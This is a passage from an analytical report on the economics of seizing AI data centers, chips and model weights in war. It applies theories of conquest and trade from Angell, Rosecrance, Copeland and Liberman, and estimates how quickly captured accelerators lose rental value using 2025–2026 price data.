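A data center also needs little inventiveness from its staff, whose job is to keep machines running. The captor's engineers can measure how many calculations the machines complete and compare that with the output of the same equipment elsewhere, though they cannot always tell whether a shortfall is sabotage. The equipment is also fairly standard, and engineers who had run Nvidia servers at home would recognize much of it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that it accounts for the large majority of a data center's capital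 cost and sells at similar prices worldwide. By Bates's reasoning, an authoritarian occupier ought to do relatively well with data centers, because few workplaces have so much machinery per worker.

Brooks himself writes that capturing paper profits is much less valuable than capturing productive assets that can add to military power in the short term. That distinction favors seizing AI chips if the captor has military uses for them.

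Seizing a data center would not give the captor its owner's business. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. A company of that size can move customers' work to its other sites, much as the Kuwaiti banks moved their deposits. The captor would have to use the compute itself or find customers willing to rent it from an occupier.

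Brooks's argument applies again once the equipment needs replacing, because the captor would have to get new accelerators from the companies in the table. In this respect, seizing a data center is more like seizing a full granary than a farm. The equipment may well be worth taking, but the captor cannot count on anyone to replace it.

The Gulf offers some evidence of how war affects investment in AI data centers. After the war with Iran began, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold by one estimate, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Some developers in the Middle East changed their rules on working in person, and one analyst thought salaries might come to include hazard pay. Brooks would expect investors and skilled workers to react this way. But the estimated effect on returns is modest. In the researchers' financial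 model, the United Arab Emirates starts as the most attractive of ten countries for a new data center. It falls about 1.7 percent behind the United States after a short war, and to sixth place, about 7.8 percent behind, after a long one.

Those figures may be too low, because insurance in the model costs at most 1 percent of capital spending a year, well below the 5 percent in the estimate. The Emirates also still had their own government and courts. Investors in an occupied country would face the added risk of confiscation, which a higher insurance premium would not remove.

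### A chip designer or an AI laboratory

Brooks's extreme example of a knowledge company was Nike, which kept its managers and researchers in Oregon and did all its manufacturing outside the United States. Nvidia similarly designs accelerators but owns no fabs. An invader who seized its headquarters would get office buildings, design files and any engineers who had not escaped. A state with a good enough fab could use the files, but only to make chips that Nvidia had already designed.

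Future designs would depend on the engineers, who would have to keep working with TSMC and the memory makers years ahead of production. Those companies are beyond the invader's reach and have strong reasons to stop cooperating. The engineers could find work in many other countries, and Rosecrance expected such people to leave. Nearly everything in Brooks's theory applies here, and it is hard to see how the invader would make money.

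The view that knowledge cannot be captured fits most of an AI laboratory, but not its model weights. Brooks and Rosecrance assumed that valuable knowledge is mostly in people's heads, so a conqueror has to get those people to use it. Model weights contain much of what a laboratory's researchers have achieved, and they work without the researchers. A conqueror with a readable copy and enough accelerators could run the model at once. As in Kuwait, though, the owner might have moved the valuable assets abroad before the soldiers arrived.

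A stolen model would also soon be out of date. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe how a better model brings in customers and revenue and gives researchers better tools for building the next one. The captor would have only one model, while its rivals kept improving theirs. It could order captive researchers to build a successor, but many AI experiments fail even when researchers choose them in good faith, so a supervisor would find it hard to catch someone choosing bad ones on purpose.

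Researchers are also often far from the accelerators they use. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco, and the New Carlisle site is in Indiana. An invader who captured only one of the two would not get both the researchers and most of their compute.

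## The view that trade beats conquest, and the realist reply

A state that cannot capture an AI laboratory's researchers can still pay to use their models, and it can buy or rent AI chips without controlling the companies that make them. Liberal scholars of international relations, who expect commerce and institutions to restrain war, have argued for more than a century that a modern state does better by trading than by conquering. Realists reply that trade helps a state only as long as its suppliers keep selling to it.

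### Angell's argument

*The Great Illusion* (Angell, 1910) made the best-known early case for trade over conquest. Norman Angell, an English journalist, wrote it during the naval arms race between Britain and Germany, when many people in both countries assumed that the winner of a war would take the loser's wealth. He argued that conquest transfers sovereignty over a territory but not the wealth in it.

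He argues that a conqueror cannot profit either by confiscating property or by leaving it alone. Wealth in a modern economy depends on credit and contracts, which work only while people expect others to honor them. Confiscation makes that confidence collapse, and because banks and businesses in different countries owe each other money, the losses spread to the conqueror's own economy. If the conqueror leaves property alone, the inhabitants keep their wealth.

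Angell's main example was a letter to a London newspaper warning that a German army might loot the Bank of England. The Bank held the reserves of the other British banks, so customers would rush to withdraw their money and every bank would stop paying. Foreigners who held bills payable in London would find them worthless. Interest rates would rise in other financial centers, share prices would fall, and German firms that relied on London for credit would be in as much trouble as British ones. Angell expected German business to press its government to leave the reserves alone, because German trade would lose many times what the army had taken.

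Angell used Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had annexed from France in 1871, to show what happens when a conqueror respects property. A critic in the Daily Mail had valued the province at $330 million and thought it brought Germany up to $40 million a year. Angell replied that it paid the imperial treasury just over $5 million, at the same rate per head as Prussia, and that governing it cost Germany more than that. Germany had captured the owners along with their property, which they still owned. He wrote that Londoners would likewise be no richer if London annexed the county of Hertford.

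Angell wrote in the preface to the 1913 edition of *The Great Illusion* that his thesis was "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". Many people remember him as saying that war had become impossible, which the First World War would seem to disprove, but World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* calls this a widespread misstatement. When the First Balkan War broke out, Winston Churchill mocked people who had called the danger of war an illusion. Angell answered that the illusion lay in the benefits of war, not in its likelihood. He thought states might well fight, because their leaders believed that conquest paid.

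### How well the argument has held up

Angell predicted that if Germany conquered Belgium, it would have to leave Belgian wealth untouched. The occupation that began in 1914 earned Germany little, but its higher taxes and idle factories showed that Belgian property was far less safe than Angell had supposed.

Occupied France is a harder case for Angell, who had called it economically impossible to exact tribute from a conquered people. Germany collected tribute through the Vichy government and could leave most factories with their owners. Angell had overlooked that a conqueror could tax a country heavily without confiscating its businesses. Germany also suffered no financial panic, which was a smaller threat by 1940 because it controlled its currency and foreign trade and had little foreign credit left to lose.

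Jones (1915) had already argued more carefully, in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, that a war of conquest could bring some economic gain, but that the expected gain was worth considerably less than the war would cost. This is close to Liberman's own position and is consistent with the French evidence.

In 1914-1918-online's *Angell, Ralph Norman* (2015), the historian Martin Ceadel separates two arguments in Angell's book. One is about financial interdependence. The other is that wealth belongs to individuals, so a country gains nothing from new territory. Ceadel points out that, by the second argument, a country would also lose nothing by surrendering territory and would have no economic reason to defend it. The financial argument does not have this problem and is more useful for thinking about data centers.

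If an occupier leaves a data center with its owner, the owner can go on renting out the accelerators. The occupier can rent them too, but it could have done that without a war, so it gains only the tax it can collect. If it confiscates the site instead, it gets the hardware, but investors have to consider what else it might confiscate and may demand higher interest. For a government that owes $1 trillion, paying one percentage point more in interest would eventually cost $10 billion a year, as much as the Carnegie study's hypothetical data center is worth over its whole life. A government that other countries' sanctions have already shut out of the bond market would not pay this extra interest.

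### The trading state and the virtual state

Angell had argued mainly that conquest fails. Richard Rosecrance, an American political scientist, added an account of how states succeed without it. His book *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986) contrasts states that seek wealth through territory with states that seek it through commerce. Kirkus Reviews (1985) singled out Japan and West Germany among his success stories. Rosecrance compared Japan to Venice.

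After trying conquest and losing the Second World War, Japan gave up its empire in East Asia, and Germany lost land in the east and was split in two. *International security and the virtual state* (Rosecrance, 2002) describes these as losses of "stocks", meaning land, people and raw materials. Countries can also grow rich through "flows" of goods, capital and technology. Within two or three decades, both countries had more than made up for their lost territory, and their economies had grown faster than the victors'.

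The growth rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because both economies started from ruins and countries often grow fast while rebuilding. Still, the comparison shows that a state can become rich soon after losing an empire, which Japanese leaders in the 1930s had thought impossible.

In the first decades after the Second World War, Rosecrance explains, goods moved across borders more easily than capital or labor, so selling abroad was the way to grow. Once capital could move, companies could also produce abroad. Rosecrance (1996), in *The Rise of the Virtual State*, extended this argument to the virtual state, which keeps research, design, finance and marketing at home and leaves much of its manufacturing to other countries. He called countries that specialize in those services "head" nations and the manufacturers "body" nations, and expected Hong Kong to be the model for the twenty-first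 century as imperial Britain had been for the nineteenth.

Rosecrance used the chip industry as an example. He described "fabless" firms, which design chips without owning a factory, and foundries, which make only other companies' chips. Because a foundry never competes with its customers in design, he thought alliances between the two would be unusually dependable. He listed Taiwan among the virtual states because it had moved much of its manufacturing elsewhere. In AI chips, however, Taiwan manufactures what the United States designs. The most valuable part for an invader is therefore the manufacturing, which Rosecrance expected to matter less.

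He also predicted that if China bullied Taiwan or mistreated Hong Kong, foreign investors would leave in large numbers. Because China's growth depended on exports, and its exports on foreign investment, their departure would weaken the country without a war. The record so far gives this prediction little support. China imposed a sweeping security law on Hong Kong in 2020, and foreign investment in China rose the next year, though partly because of the recovery from the pandemic. An invasion of Taiwan would frighten investors far more than the security law did.

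### Why a rich state might not profit even from oil

Angell and Rosecrance both had trouble explaining why powerful states have stopped taking assets such as oil fields, which are easy to exploit. In *Crude Calculations*, Andrew Coe and Jonathan Markowitz base their explanation on the conqueror's productivity, which has two opposite effects.

A more productive state can equip its soldiers better, so it needs fewer of them to win a war and hold the territory. That makes conquest cheaper to carry out. But each person it sends would have produced more at home, so it also gives up more for every soldier, engineer and administrator. Whether conquest gets more or less profitable as a country develops depends on which effect is larger:

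*Forgone production = people needed × what each would have produced at home*

In the invented example below, two states consider seizing the same oil field.

| | Poorer state | Richer state |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output per worker | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| People needed to take and hold the field | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Forgone production per year | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Income from the oil per year | $6 billion | $6 billion |
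| Result | Gains $4 billion | Loses $4 billion |

The richer state needs only a quarter as many people, but each is twenty times as productive, so the cost is five times as high. To profit, it would have to carry out the conquest with fewer than 60,000 people. Coe and Markowitz conclude that rich states are now in roughly this position, and that even oil is no longer worth the people and capital that conquest takes.

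The war over Kuwait fits the theory. Iraq, which was much poorer per head than the Western powers, seized the oil fields in 1990. The United States and its allies drove the Iraqi army out but left the oil to Kuwait. A norm against conquest would explain their restraint equally well, so this case alone cannot show that the theory is right.

The calculation also assumes that the soldiers would otherwise be doing productive work. A state that keeps a large army anyway has already given up most of that production, so sending troops abroad costs it less than the figure in the table. The same is true of a state with high unemployment.

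If Liberman's figure of one half applied to the Carnegie study's hypothetical data center, a captor would gain about $1.2 billion a year at first. The richer state in the example could commit 12,000 people before the value of what they would otherwise have produced equaled that gain. That many people could easily guard one site but could not occupy a country of any size. The poorer state could commit 240,000, if it had an army able to win the war. By this reasoning, the state with the most to gain from seizing compute is one with modern weapons and low wages.

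### Trade works while access lasts

Rosecrance wrote that states have less need to own assets abroad if "durable access" to them "can be assured". Realists doubt that anyone can assure it, because under anarchy no court can force a foreign government to keep selling.

Rosecrance conceded that virtual states may be vulnerable in wartime, when they have to gather supplies from several allies at once. One of his answers was that rivals would come to depend on trade just as much and so be equally vulnerable. Another was that the great powers would act together as "shield powers" to protect the trading system from aggressors. By his own account, such a coalition had existed only once before, from 1815 to 1848.

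Rosecrance's model cases, Japan and West Germany, gave up conquest under American protection. The United States kept troops in both countries, and its navy guarded the sea routes that carried Japan's oil. Rosecrance himself notes that the closest economic ties during the Cold War were between countries on the same side. A realist can therefore accept his account of Japanese prosperity and still deny that a state without such a protector could safely copy Japan.

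### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, tried to settle the dispute by asking what a state expects to happen to its trade. Liberals say that dependence on trade gives a state too much to lose from war, while realists say that it leaves the state exposed and gives it a reason to seize what it needs. Copeland thinks that dependence gives a state a strong reason to keep the peace when it expects trade to continue, but a reason to fight, ideally before it grows weaker, when it expects its suppliers to cut it off.

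Suppose a state gains 50 units a year from imports. It would lose 80 if they were cut off, because it has closed its own industries and reorganized its economy around them. If it sees a 90 percent chance that trade will continue, the expected value of peace is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 80, or 37. If it sees only a 30 percent chance, the value falls to −41. If war would leave it 20 worse off on balance, it prefers peace in the first case and war in the second, although it is equally dependent on trade in both. At the same 30 percent chance, a less dependent state, with 10 to gain and 10 to lose, would expect −4 from peace and would still prefer it to war.

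The war in this example loses 20 units, so it does not pay in the sense that Angell or Liberman had in mind. The state chooses war because it expects peace to be worse. Copeland's theory explains why a government might start a war that economists would call a bad investment, but it does not show that conquest is profitable.

Copeland has since applied the theory to the United States. According to a review from the Independent Institute, an American research organization, he argues that the country turned to imperialism around 1898 because European powers threatened to shut it out of foreign markets and resources. He also traces the early Cold War partly to trade. The United States ended its wartime aid to the Soviet Union in 1944 and 1945 and shifted resources to Western Europe, which made Soviet leaders fear that trade would decline. The theory is difficult to test because a government's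 expectations are hard to observe, and a historian who knows that a war or rivalry followed can usually find an official who was pessimistic.

A supplier could promise its customers that it will keep selling, but it might break the promise later. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call this an economic commitment problem. They expect it to be most dangerous when the weaker state has a small sphere of influence and when institutions do little to restrain the stronger state. They illustrate the theory with the Second World War.

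### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Japan is the standard example. It produced very little oil and bought about four-fifths of what it used from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the American government froze Japan's assets, which stopped the oil sales. Britain and the Dutch government in exile imposed their own restrictions. Japan had enough oil in reserve for two years at most, and its navy could not fight without fuel.

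Japanese leaders could have tried to get the oil back by withdrawing from Indochina and China, as the United States wanted, but they decided instead to take the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. They attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December to protect the route south, and by the spring of 1942 Japan held the oil fields.

Copeland's theory fits these months well. Japan depended heavily on imported oil, its leaders saw little prospect of renewed sales on terms they would accept, and it used up more fuel each month it waited. Liberals object that Japan had brought the embargo on itself, and that a trading state would never have been in this position. Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and the United States went on selling it oil for the first four years.

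The objection is fair as a judgment on Japanese policy, but it does not remove the danger for a supplier considering an embargo. The United States meant to restrain Japan, but the embargo gave Japanese leaders a deadline to fight or give way.

Taking the oil fields did not solve Japan's problem for long. The Dutch had wrecked many of the installations. Japanese engineers repaired a good part of them, but American submarines and aircraft sank the tankers that carried the oil home, and by 1945 hardly any was reaching Japan. After the war Japan bought oil on the open market and became one of the richest countries in the world. This history supports Rosecrance's view that trade would have served Japan better, though Copeland better explains why it attacked.

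### Why protectionism makes conquest more attractive

Liberman agrees with the liberals that wars of conquest are more likely when countries close their markets to each other, because a state that trades little has little trade to lose. His study of occupations contradicts them on other points.

In the example of the invented territory from the start of the report, sanctions and lost trade took 10 of the conqueror's 22 units a year, so it needed twelve and a half years to recover the cost of the war. If other states had cut off the same trade before the war, the conqueror would have kept all 22 units and recovered the cost in just under seven years, even though the territory's yield was the same.

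Liberman's evidence that occupation can be profitable therefore supports the liberal policy of open trade. If a ruthless invader can profit from an industrial economy, open trade is one thing that can still make the invasion a loss overall.

### A state that needs foreign compute

Each of these theories implies something about a state that depends on other countries for its compute, though none was written with AI chips in mind.

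| Theory | With open markets | Under an embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Angell | The state buys or rents, since confiscation would damage its own credit | Confiscation still hurts it, unless it has little credit left to lose |
| Rosecrance | It pays for compute by exporting what it does best | It looks for other suppliers or makes concessions, but the theory's main condition has failed |
| Coe and Markowitz | A rich state gives up more than it gains by seizing compute | Compute is worth more to the state than before, so a seizure is more likely to cover its cost |
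| Copeland | It keeps the peace if it expects sales to continue | It is most likely to fight if it is very dependent and sees no way to restore sales |
| Liberman | It has a great deal of trade to lose | It has less to lose, so the same seizure pays better |

All five theories predict that the state will buy or rent when markets are open and everyone expects them to stay open. They disagree most about what happens when the market is open but the buyer expects it to close. In Angell's and Rosecrance's theories, the state has no reason to attack while it can still buy, whereas Copeland considers this a dangerous moment. The disagreement has practical importance because the United States controls chip exports to China.

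A state under embargo weighs seizing compute against going without it, which could be much worse than paying the market price. It also has choices other than seizure. With enough engineers and time, it can try to build its own chip industry, whereas Japan could not create oil deposits on its own territory.

A chip embargo would also give a state that owns its chips more time than the oil embargo gave Japan. Japan burned its oil reserves, so every month of waiting made it weaker in absolute terms. AI chips keep working after the seller stops shipping new ones, so the state would fall behind its rivals gradually, and its leaders would have less reason to strike at once. But a state that rents compute from data centers abroad could lose access the same day the owners decided to cut it off.

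## How quickly captured chips lose their value

An AI chip can lose most of its value while it still works, because newer chips do the same work for less money. Economists call this fall in what an asset can earn or sell for economic depreciation, and it may differ from the depreciation schedule in a company's accounts. Farmland hardly depreciates, but if chips depreciate fast enough, a conqueror who seized them would have only a few years to recover the cost of the war.

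### How a falling rent affects value

Suppose an asset earns a rent R in its first year, after running costs, and the rent then falls by the same fraction d every year. Money that arrives later is worth less, because money in hand could earn interest in the meantime. To allow for this, divide each year's rent by 1 + r for every year of waiting, where r is the discount rate. If each rent arrives at the end of its year, the asset's present value V is

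*V = R/(1 + r) + R(1 − d)/(1 + r)² + R(1 − d)²/(1 + r)³ + …*

Each term equals the previous one multiplied by (1 − d)/(1 + r). A series like this adds up to its first term divided by one minus the multiplier, which simplifies to

*V = R/(r + d)*

At a discount rate of 5 percent, land that yields a constant annual rent R is worth R/0.05, or 20 years' rent. A chip whose rent starts at R and falls 30 percent a year is worth R/(0.05 + 0.30), or a little under three years' rent at the starting rate.

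Delay also costs the owner of a chip much more than the owner of land. A captor who needs a year to restart an asset loses the first year's rent and then starts from a lower rent. An asset worth V if it ran immediately is therefore worth V × (1 − d)/(1 + r), where d is the yearly decline in rent and r is the discount rate.

| | Land | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in rent | None | 30 percent |
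| Value in years of rent | 20 | 2.9 |
| Value lost if restarting takes one year | 5 percent | 33 percent |
| Value lost if restarting takes two years | 9 percent | 56 percent |

The conqueror in the invented example from the start of the report took in 30 units a year, had yearly costs of 18 and needed twelve and a half years to pay for the war. If the 30 units came from chips and fell by 30 percent a year, the conqueror would clear 12 units in the first year and 3 in the second. It would then have recovered a tenth of what the war cost, and it would lose money in the third year.

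The same arithmetic applies to the Carnegie study's hypothetical data center. If Liberman's figure of one half held, a captor would take about $1.2 billion in the first year. That income would be worth $24 billion if it continued unchanged forever, but $3.4 billion if rents fell 30 percent a year, or $2.3 billion if restarting also took a year. The captor would still have to pay for electricity. These results depend heavily on the 30 percent annual decline, which is only an assumption so far.

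### The case for rapid loss

Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 American housing collapse, argued in November 2025 that technology companies were inflating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Ma 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*).

Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, set out a fuller argument that December in the center's *AI Chip Lifespans*. Nvidia had answered its critics by pointing to the market for older chips. A chip that once trained leading models can move on to inference (running finished models for users) and later to general scientific computing. Kshirsagar doubted that there were enough buyers for these later uses. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data center equipment a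 year, and most businesses rent their AI from large cloud companies instead of running it themselves. A better chip also comes out roughly every year, so owners have to find buyers for each batch of old chips before the next arrives.

Newer chips also do more work per watt. A data center that cannot get more electricity must choose between running an old chip and using that power for a new one that earns several times as much. Eventually the old chip may not cover its running costs. For example, a hypothetical chip rents for $2.00 an hour and costs $0.50 an hour to run. If the rent falls 30 percent a year, it drops to $0.48 in the fifth year, and the owner switches the chip off even though it still works.

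Kshirsagar cited the fall in H100 rents from a peak of more than $8 an hour to around $2.50. An index from Silicon Data, which tracks chip prices, was even lower in mid-December 2025, at $2.10 for an H100 and $1.35 for the older A100. Kshirsagar thought these rents barely exceeded the cost of keeping the machines on.

### What happened to rents in 2026

The price of a one-year H100 contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports these prices from a survey of more than 100 companies that rent out or use accelerators. Some customers were renewing contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and capacity for rent by the hour had sold out.

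Later figures are harder to compare because they measure different kinds of price. A contract price holds for a fixed term, while a spot or on-demand price applies to short rentals without a commitment. An advertised price is what a provider asks, which may be more than anyone pays. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised rate 79 cents higher than an index of completed rentals from specialist cloud companies. In November, Silicon Data's H100 index was nearly 60 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100's rental price slightly lower.

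| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| October 16, 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals | EconoTimes |
| October 12–18, 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised, on demand | EconoTimes |
| November 2026 | about $3.11 | Silicon Data's rental index | Sing Tao Daily |
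| November 28, 2026 | $2.95 | Implied rental price | EconoTimes |

Even the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, became more expensive. Ornn, another company that tracks chip prices, reports in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that the A100's spot price rose 20 percent between March and September 2026. The share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74 to 90 percent, even though providers listed 13 percent more of them. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, told investors that its prices for the A100 and H100 generations had risen 30 to 50 percent in one quarter.

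None of this brought the H100 back to its early prices. Silicon Data's index was still below its starting level in September 2024. The longest price record is in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Its index, which combines spot and contract prices and gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies, fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. That is about 30 percent a year, the same as the assumed rate, but all of the fall happened before August 2025.

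Prices for one-year contracts suggest that chips lose value more slowly than 30 percent a year. The price was about $3.05 in early 2023, taking the middle of the surveyed range, and had fallen to $1.70 by October 2025, or about 21 percent a year. By April 2026 it had risen to $2.40, so the average fall since early 2023 was 8 percent a year. A fall of 30 percent a year would have brought the price close to $1.05 by then.

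This also counts against Burry's accounting argument. Spreading a chip's cost evenly over six years makes sense if the chip earns roughly the same amount each year and then stops earning. After three years, an H100 on a new one-year contract was earning 79 percent of the original price, which is much closer to that pattern than to a collapse. But the H100 entered its fourth year during a shortage, and later chips may not. Both sides of the dispute have reasons to be biased, since Burry's fund had bet against Nvidia and SemiAnalysis arranges some chip rentals.

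Sale prices are less reliable than rents. Philpot reports in *Used GPUs for AI* that a new H100 cost $25,000 to $40,000 from mid-2024 to early 2026, while used ones sold for as much as $50,000 at the height of the 2024 shortage and then dropped sharply. An index from Barkr, a used-chip trader, compares prices for the same models over time. It rose from 100 in July 2024 to a record 118.2 in March 2026. One-year H100 rental contracts cost almost the same at both dates, so buyers were paying more for about the same income, presumably because they expected it to last longer or could not get new chips.

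*Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) lists new A100 cards with 40 gigabytes of memory at $10,000 to $12,000 and refurbished ones at about $7,800. A commenter on Reddit mentioned used cards at $2,000 to $4,000. These are asking prices from different sellers, and a captor selling thousands of chips without a warranty or clear title would probably get less.

### Why old chips became more expensive

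SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to a shortage. Demand jumped in early 2026 as people generated more images and video and began using AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Memory became scarce at the same time, and contract prices for some types reached four or five times what they had been a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or gave up on new data centers. Customers who could not get new chips competed for old ones.

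Software has also made old chips more useful. Alpine Macro, an investment research firm that Ma cites, estimated that better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first. Inference often does not need the latest hardware, and a company can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

Ornn tested this by comparing the cost of producing text on different chips at September's spot rents. The cheapest chip depended on the model. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that uses only a small part of its network for each word, an A100 at full use produced a million tokens (words or parts of words) for $0.12, compared with $0.27 on an H100 and $0.15 on a B200. For an older model that uses its whole network for each word, the A100 cost $0.28, slightly more than the H100 and well above the B200's $0.16. The A100's advantage comes partly from its low rent, which could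 roughly double before the H100 became cheaper for gpt-oss-120b. The measurements come from different test setups, so small differences mean little.

The website ZeroHedge, cited by Sing Tao Daily, attributes part of the rise in rents to tighter lending. Companies often borrow to buy accelerators and use the chips as security for the loan. If lenders will advance less against each chip, companies that would have bought chips have to rent them, which raises rents even when demand for compute hasn't grown.

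A captor that rents out seized chips gains from high rents, whatever their cause. If it uses the chips itself, it gains from better software but not from high rents caused by a credit squeeze among American cloud companies.

### Whether high rents will last

Chip rents cannot rise indefinitely if what the chips produce keeps getting cheaper. The Axios article *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price of tokens plunged in 2026 while chip rents rose. Cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic drove token prices down. Businesses used much more AI, but the growth in their spending on it slowed sharply. An AI company can absorb higher rents for a time, especially if each chip produces more tokens than before, but it must eventually cover them from what customers pay.

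By late November there were signs of a surplus. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* adds that brokers had seen AI startups quietly looking for others to rent their servers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. Parekh expects American limits on Chinese access to chips in Southeast Asia to free up more capacity. The decline had not spread to the H100 by November 28, when its implied rent was up 2.1 percent for the week and the B300's was down 5.7 percent.

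A conqueror that planned a seizure based on chip rents in October 2026 might find those rents much lower by the time it had the chips running.

### What rate a captor should assume

Ornn publishes estimates of what each chip should rent for over different contract lengths. These imply the rent the analysts expect in the fourth and fifth years from now, relative to the current one-month price. The last three columns below convert those expectations into a yearly fall in rent and put it into the formula, again with a 5 percent discount rate.

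| Chip | Expected rent in years four and five, as a share of today's | Yearly fall | Value in years of rent | Value lost if restarting takes one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 74 percent | 7 percent | 8.2 | 12 percent |
| H100 | 47 percent | 17 percent | 4.5 | 21 percent |
| B300 | 43 percent | 19 percent | 4.2 | 23 percent |
| H200 | 33 percent | 24 percent | 3.4 | 28 percent |
| B200 | 31 percent | 25 percent | 3.3 | 29 percent |

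These prices are indicators produced by Ornn's analysts, and nobody is obliged to trade at them. Prices in actual long contracts suggest faster depreciation. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, found that prices in contracts of five years or more are between a quarter and just under half of those for a commitment of a few months. If that gap reflected only expected depreciation, rents would have to fall by at least 40 percent a year. But owners also accept less for a long contract because they can borrow against it, and a shortage had raised short-term prices in October.

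It seems reasonable to assume that fairly new chips lose roughly 15 to 30 percent of their value a year. The assumption of 30 percent is at the pessimistic end, but even at 15 percent, a chip is worth only five years' rent, a quarter as much as land with the same initial rent.

The A100 does better in the table because it has already lost much of its value. A captor would keep a larger share of that value, but the chip's low rent means there is less of it to capture. The newest chips are the most valuable to seize, but Ornn expects their rents to fall fastest, except for the B300's.

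These are market rates, and they may be too high for a state that cannot buy on the market. An American company retires an H100 when it can get something better, but a state under embargo has to compare it with what its own factories produce. Alpine Macro judged China's supply of AI chips to be several generations behind America's in quality. Kshirsagar's point about electricity is also weaker if the state has no better chips to run. For such a state, captured chips would lose their usefulness only as fast as its other options improved. This makes seizure more attractive to the kind of state that Copeland considers most likely to fight. But if it planned to rent the chips to foreigners, it would face the same falling prices as everyone else.

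### How long the chips last

The formula includes rent from all future years, which matters little when rents fall quickly. If rents fall 30 percent a year, the first five years supply 87 percent of a chip's value. When rents fall slowly, the result depends much more on how long the hardware lasts. If the A100s in the table wore out after another five years, they would be worth 3.8 years' rent instead of 8.2.

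Well-kept chips can last longer than the six years over which companies often depreciate them. According to Alpine Macro, Google was running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, at full capacity in late 2025. Some customers have renewed H100 contracts through 2028, when the earliest of those chips will be about six years old. Ornn's five-year price for the A100 assumes that the chip will still be in use more than eleven years after Nvidia announced it, though no A100 is yet that old.

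Large clusters nevertheless suffer frequent faults. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and faults in the chips or their memory caused more than half of them. At that rate, a cluster would have roughly one such fault a year for every ten chips. Many of these faults need only a restart or a minor repair, so the share of chips that fail permanently each year is lower.

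Failures reduce a captor's income in the same way as falling rents. If a fraction f of the chips fails permanently each year and the captor cannot replace them, the value is approximately

*V = R/(r + d + f)*

Given the H100's expected fall of 17 percent a year, a hypothetical failure rate of 5 percent a year would reduce the stock's value from about 4.5 years' rent to about 3.7. The owner of a data center can avoid much of this loss by buying parts, but a captor may be unable to buy them.

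A finite working life also changes the cost of delay when rents are rising. If a captor had seized H100s in November 2025 and needed a year to restart them, it could then have rented them out for almost 60 percent more than when it took them, which is better than the formula predicts. But it would have lost a year's income, and the chips would have been a year closer to obsolescence.

### A shrinking share of the world's compute

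Realists care about a state's strength relative to its rivals, and a captured stock of chips can add less and less to that strength even if it keeps its earning power. A conqueror who takes a tenth of the world's farmland still has about a tenth of it ten years later, but rivals keep building more compute. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year and the captor added none, a captured tenth would shrink to a twentieth of the total after one year and a fortieth after two.

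The real rate appears to be at least close to that, judging by sales. Nvidia's data center revenue was $89.0 billion in the quarter ending in July 2026, up 117 percent from a year earlier, according to IntuitionLabs, which cites a company filing. If sales kept growing at that pace, the stock of chips would eventually grow as fast. At that rate, a captured tenth of the stock would shrink to 2.1 percent of the total after two years and 1 percent after three.

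Revenue is an imperfect measure of compute. Higher prices raise revenue without adding processing capacity, and memory now makes up 30 to 40 percent of the cost of building an accelerator. But each new generation usually does more calculation per dollar, so compute can grow faster than spending. If the stock tripled every year, the captured tenth would fall to 1.1 percent of the total after two years.

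A tenth is also more than any plausible conqueror could take, since by the Carnegie study's estimate the whole European Union has less than 5 percent. If the total grew as fast as Nvidia's sales, a 5 percent share would shrink to about 1 percent in two years.

A falling share matters most in a race to train the best models, where the largest clusters have an advantage. It matters less for jobs that need a fixed amount of compute, such as sorting satellite images or planning supply routes. Chips that could handle those jobs when they were seized can still handle them two years later. Better software may let the same chips do more, though the captor's rivals benefit from it too.

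The comparison also depends on the rival. A state that held 2 percent of the world's compute and seized another 2 percent would double its capacity but soon fall further behind the United States. If neither it nor a neighbor could buy new chips, its advantage over that neighbor could last as long as the hardware did.

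## Whether a captured data center or chip factory would keep working

All of these estimates assume that a captor can get seized chips running within a year or two. How realistic that is depends on what the captor has taken. Chips that are carried away need a new building with power and cooling. A data center that stays in place needs electricity, parts and people from the surrounding country, and a chip factory also needs a constant supply of materials from abroad.

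### Carrying the chips away

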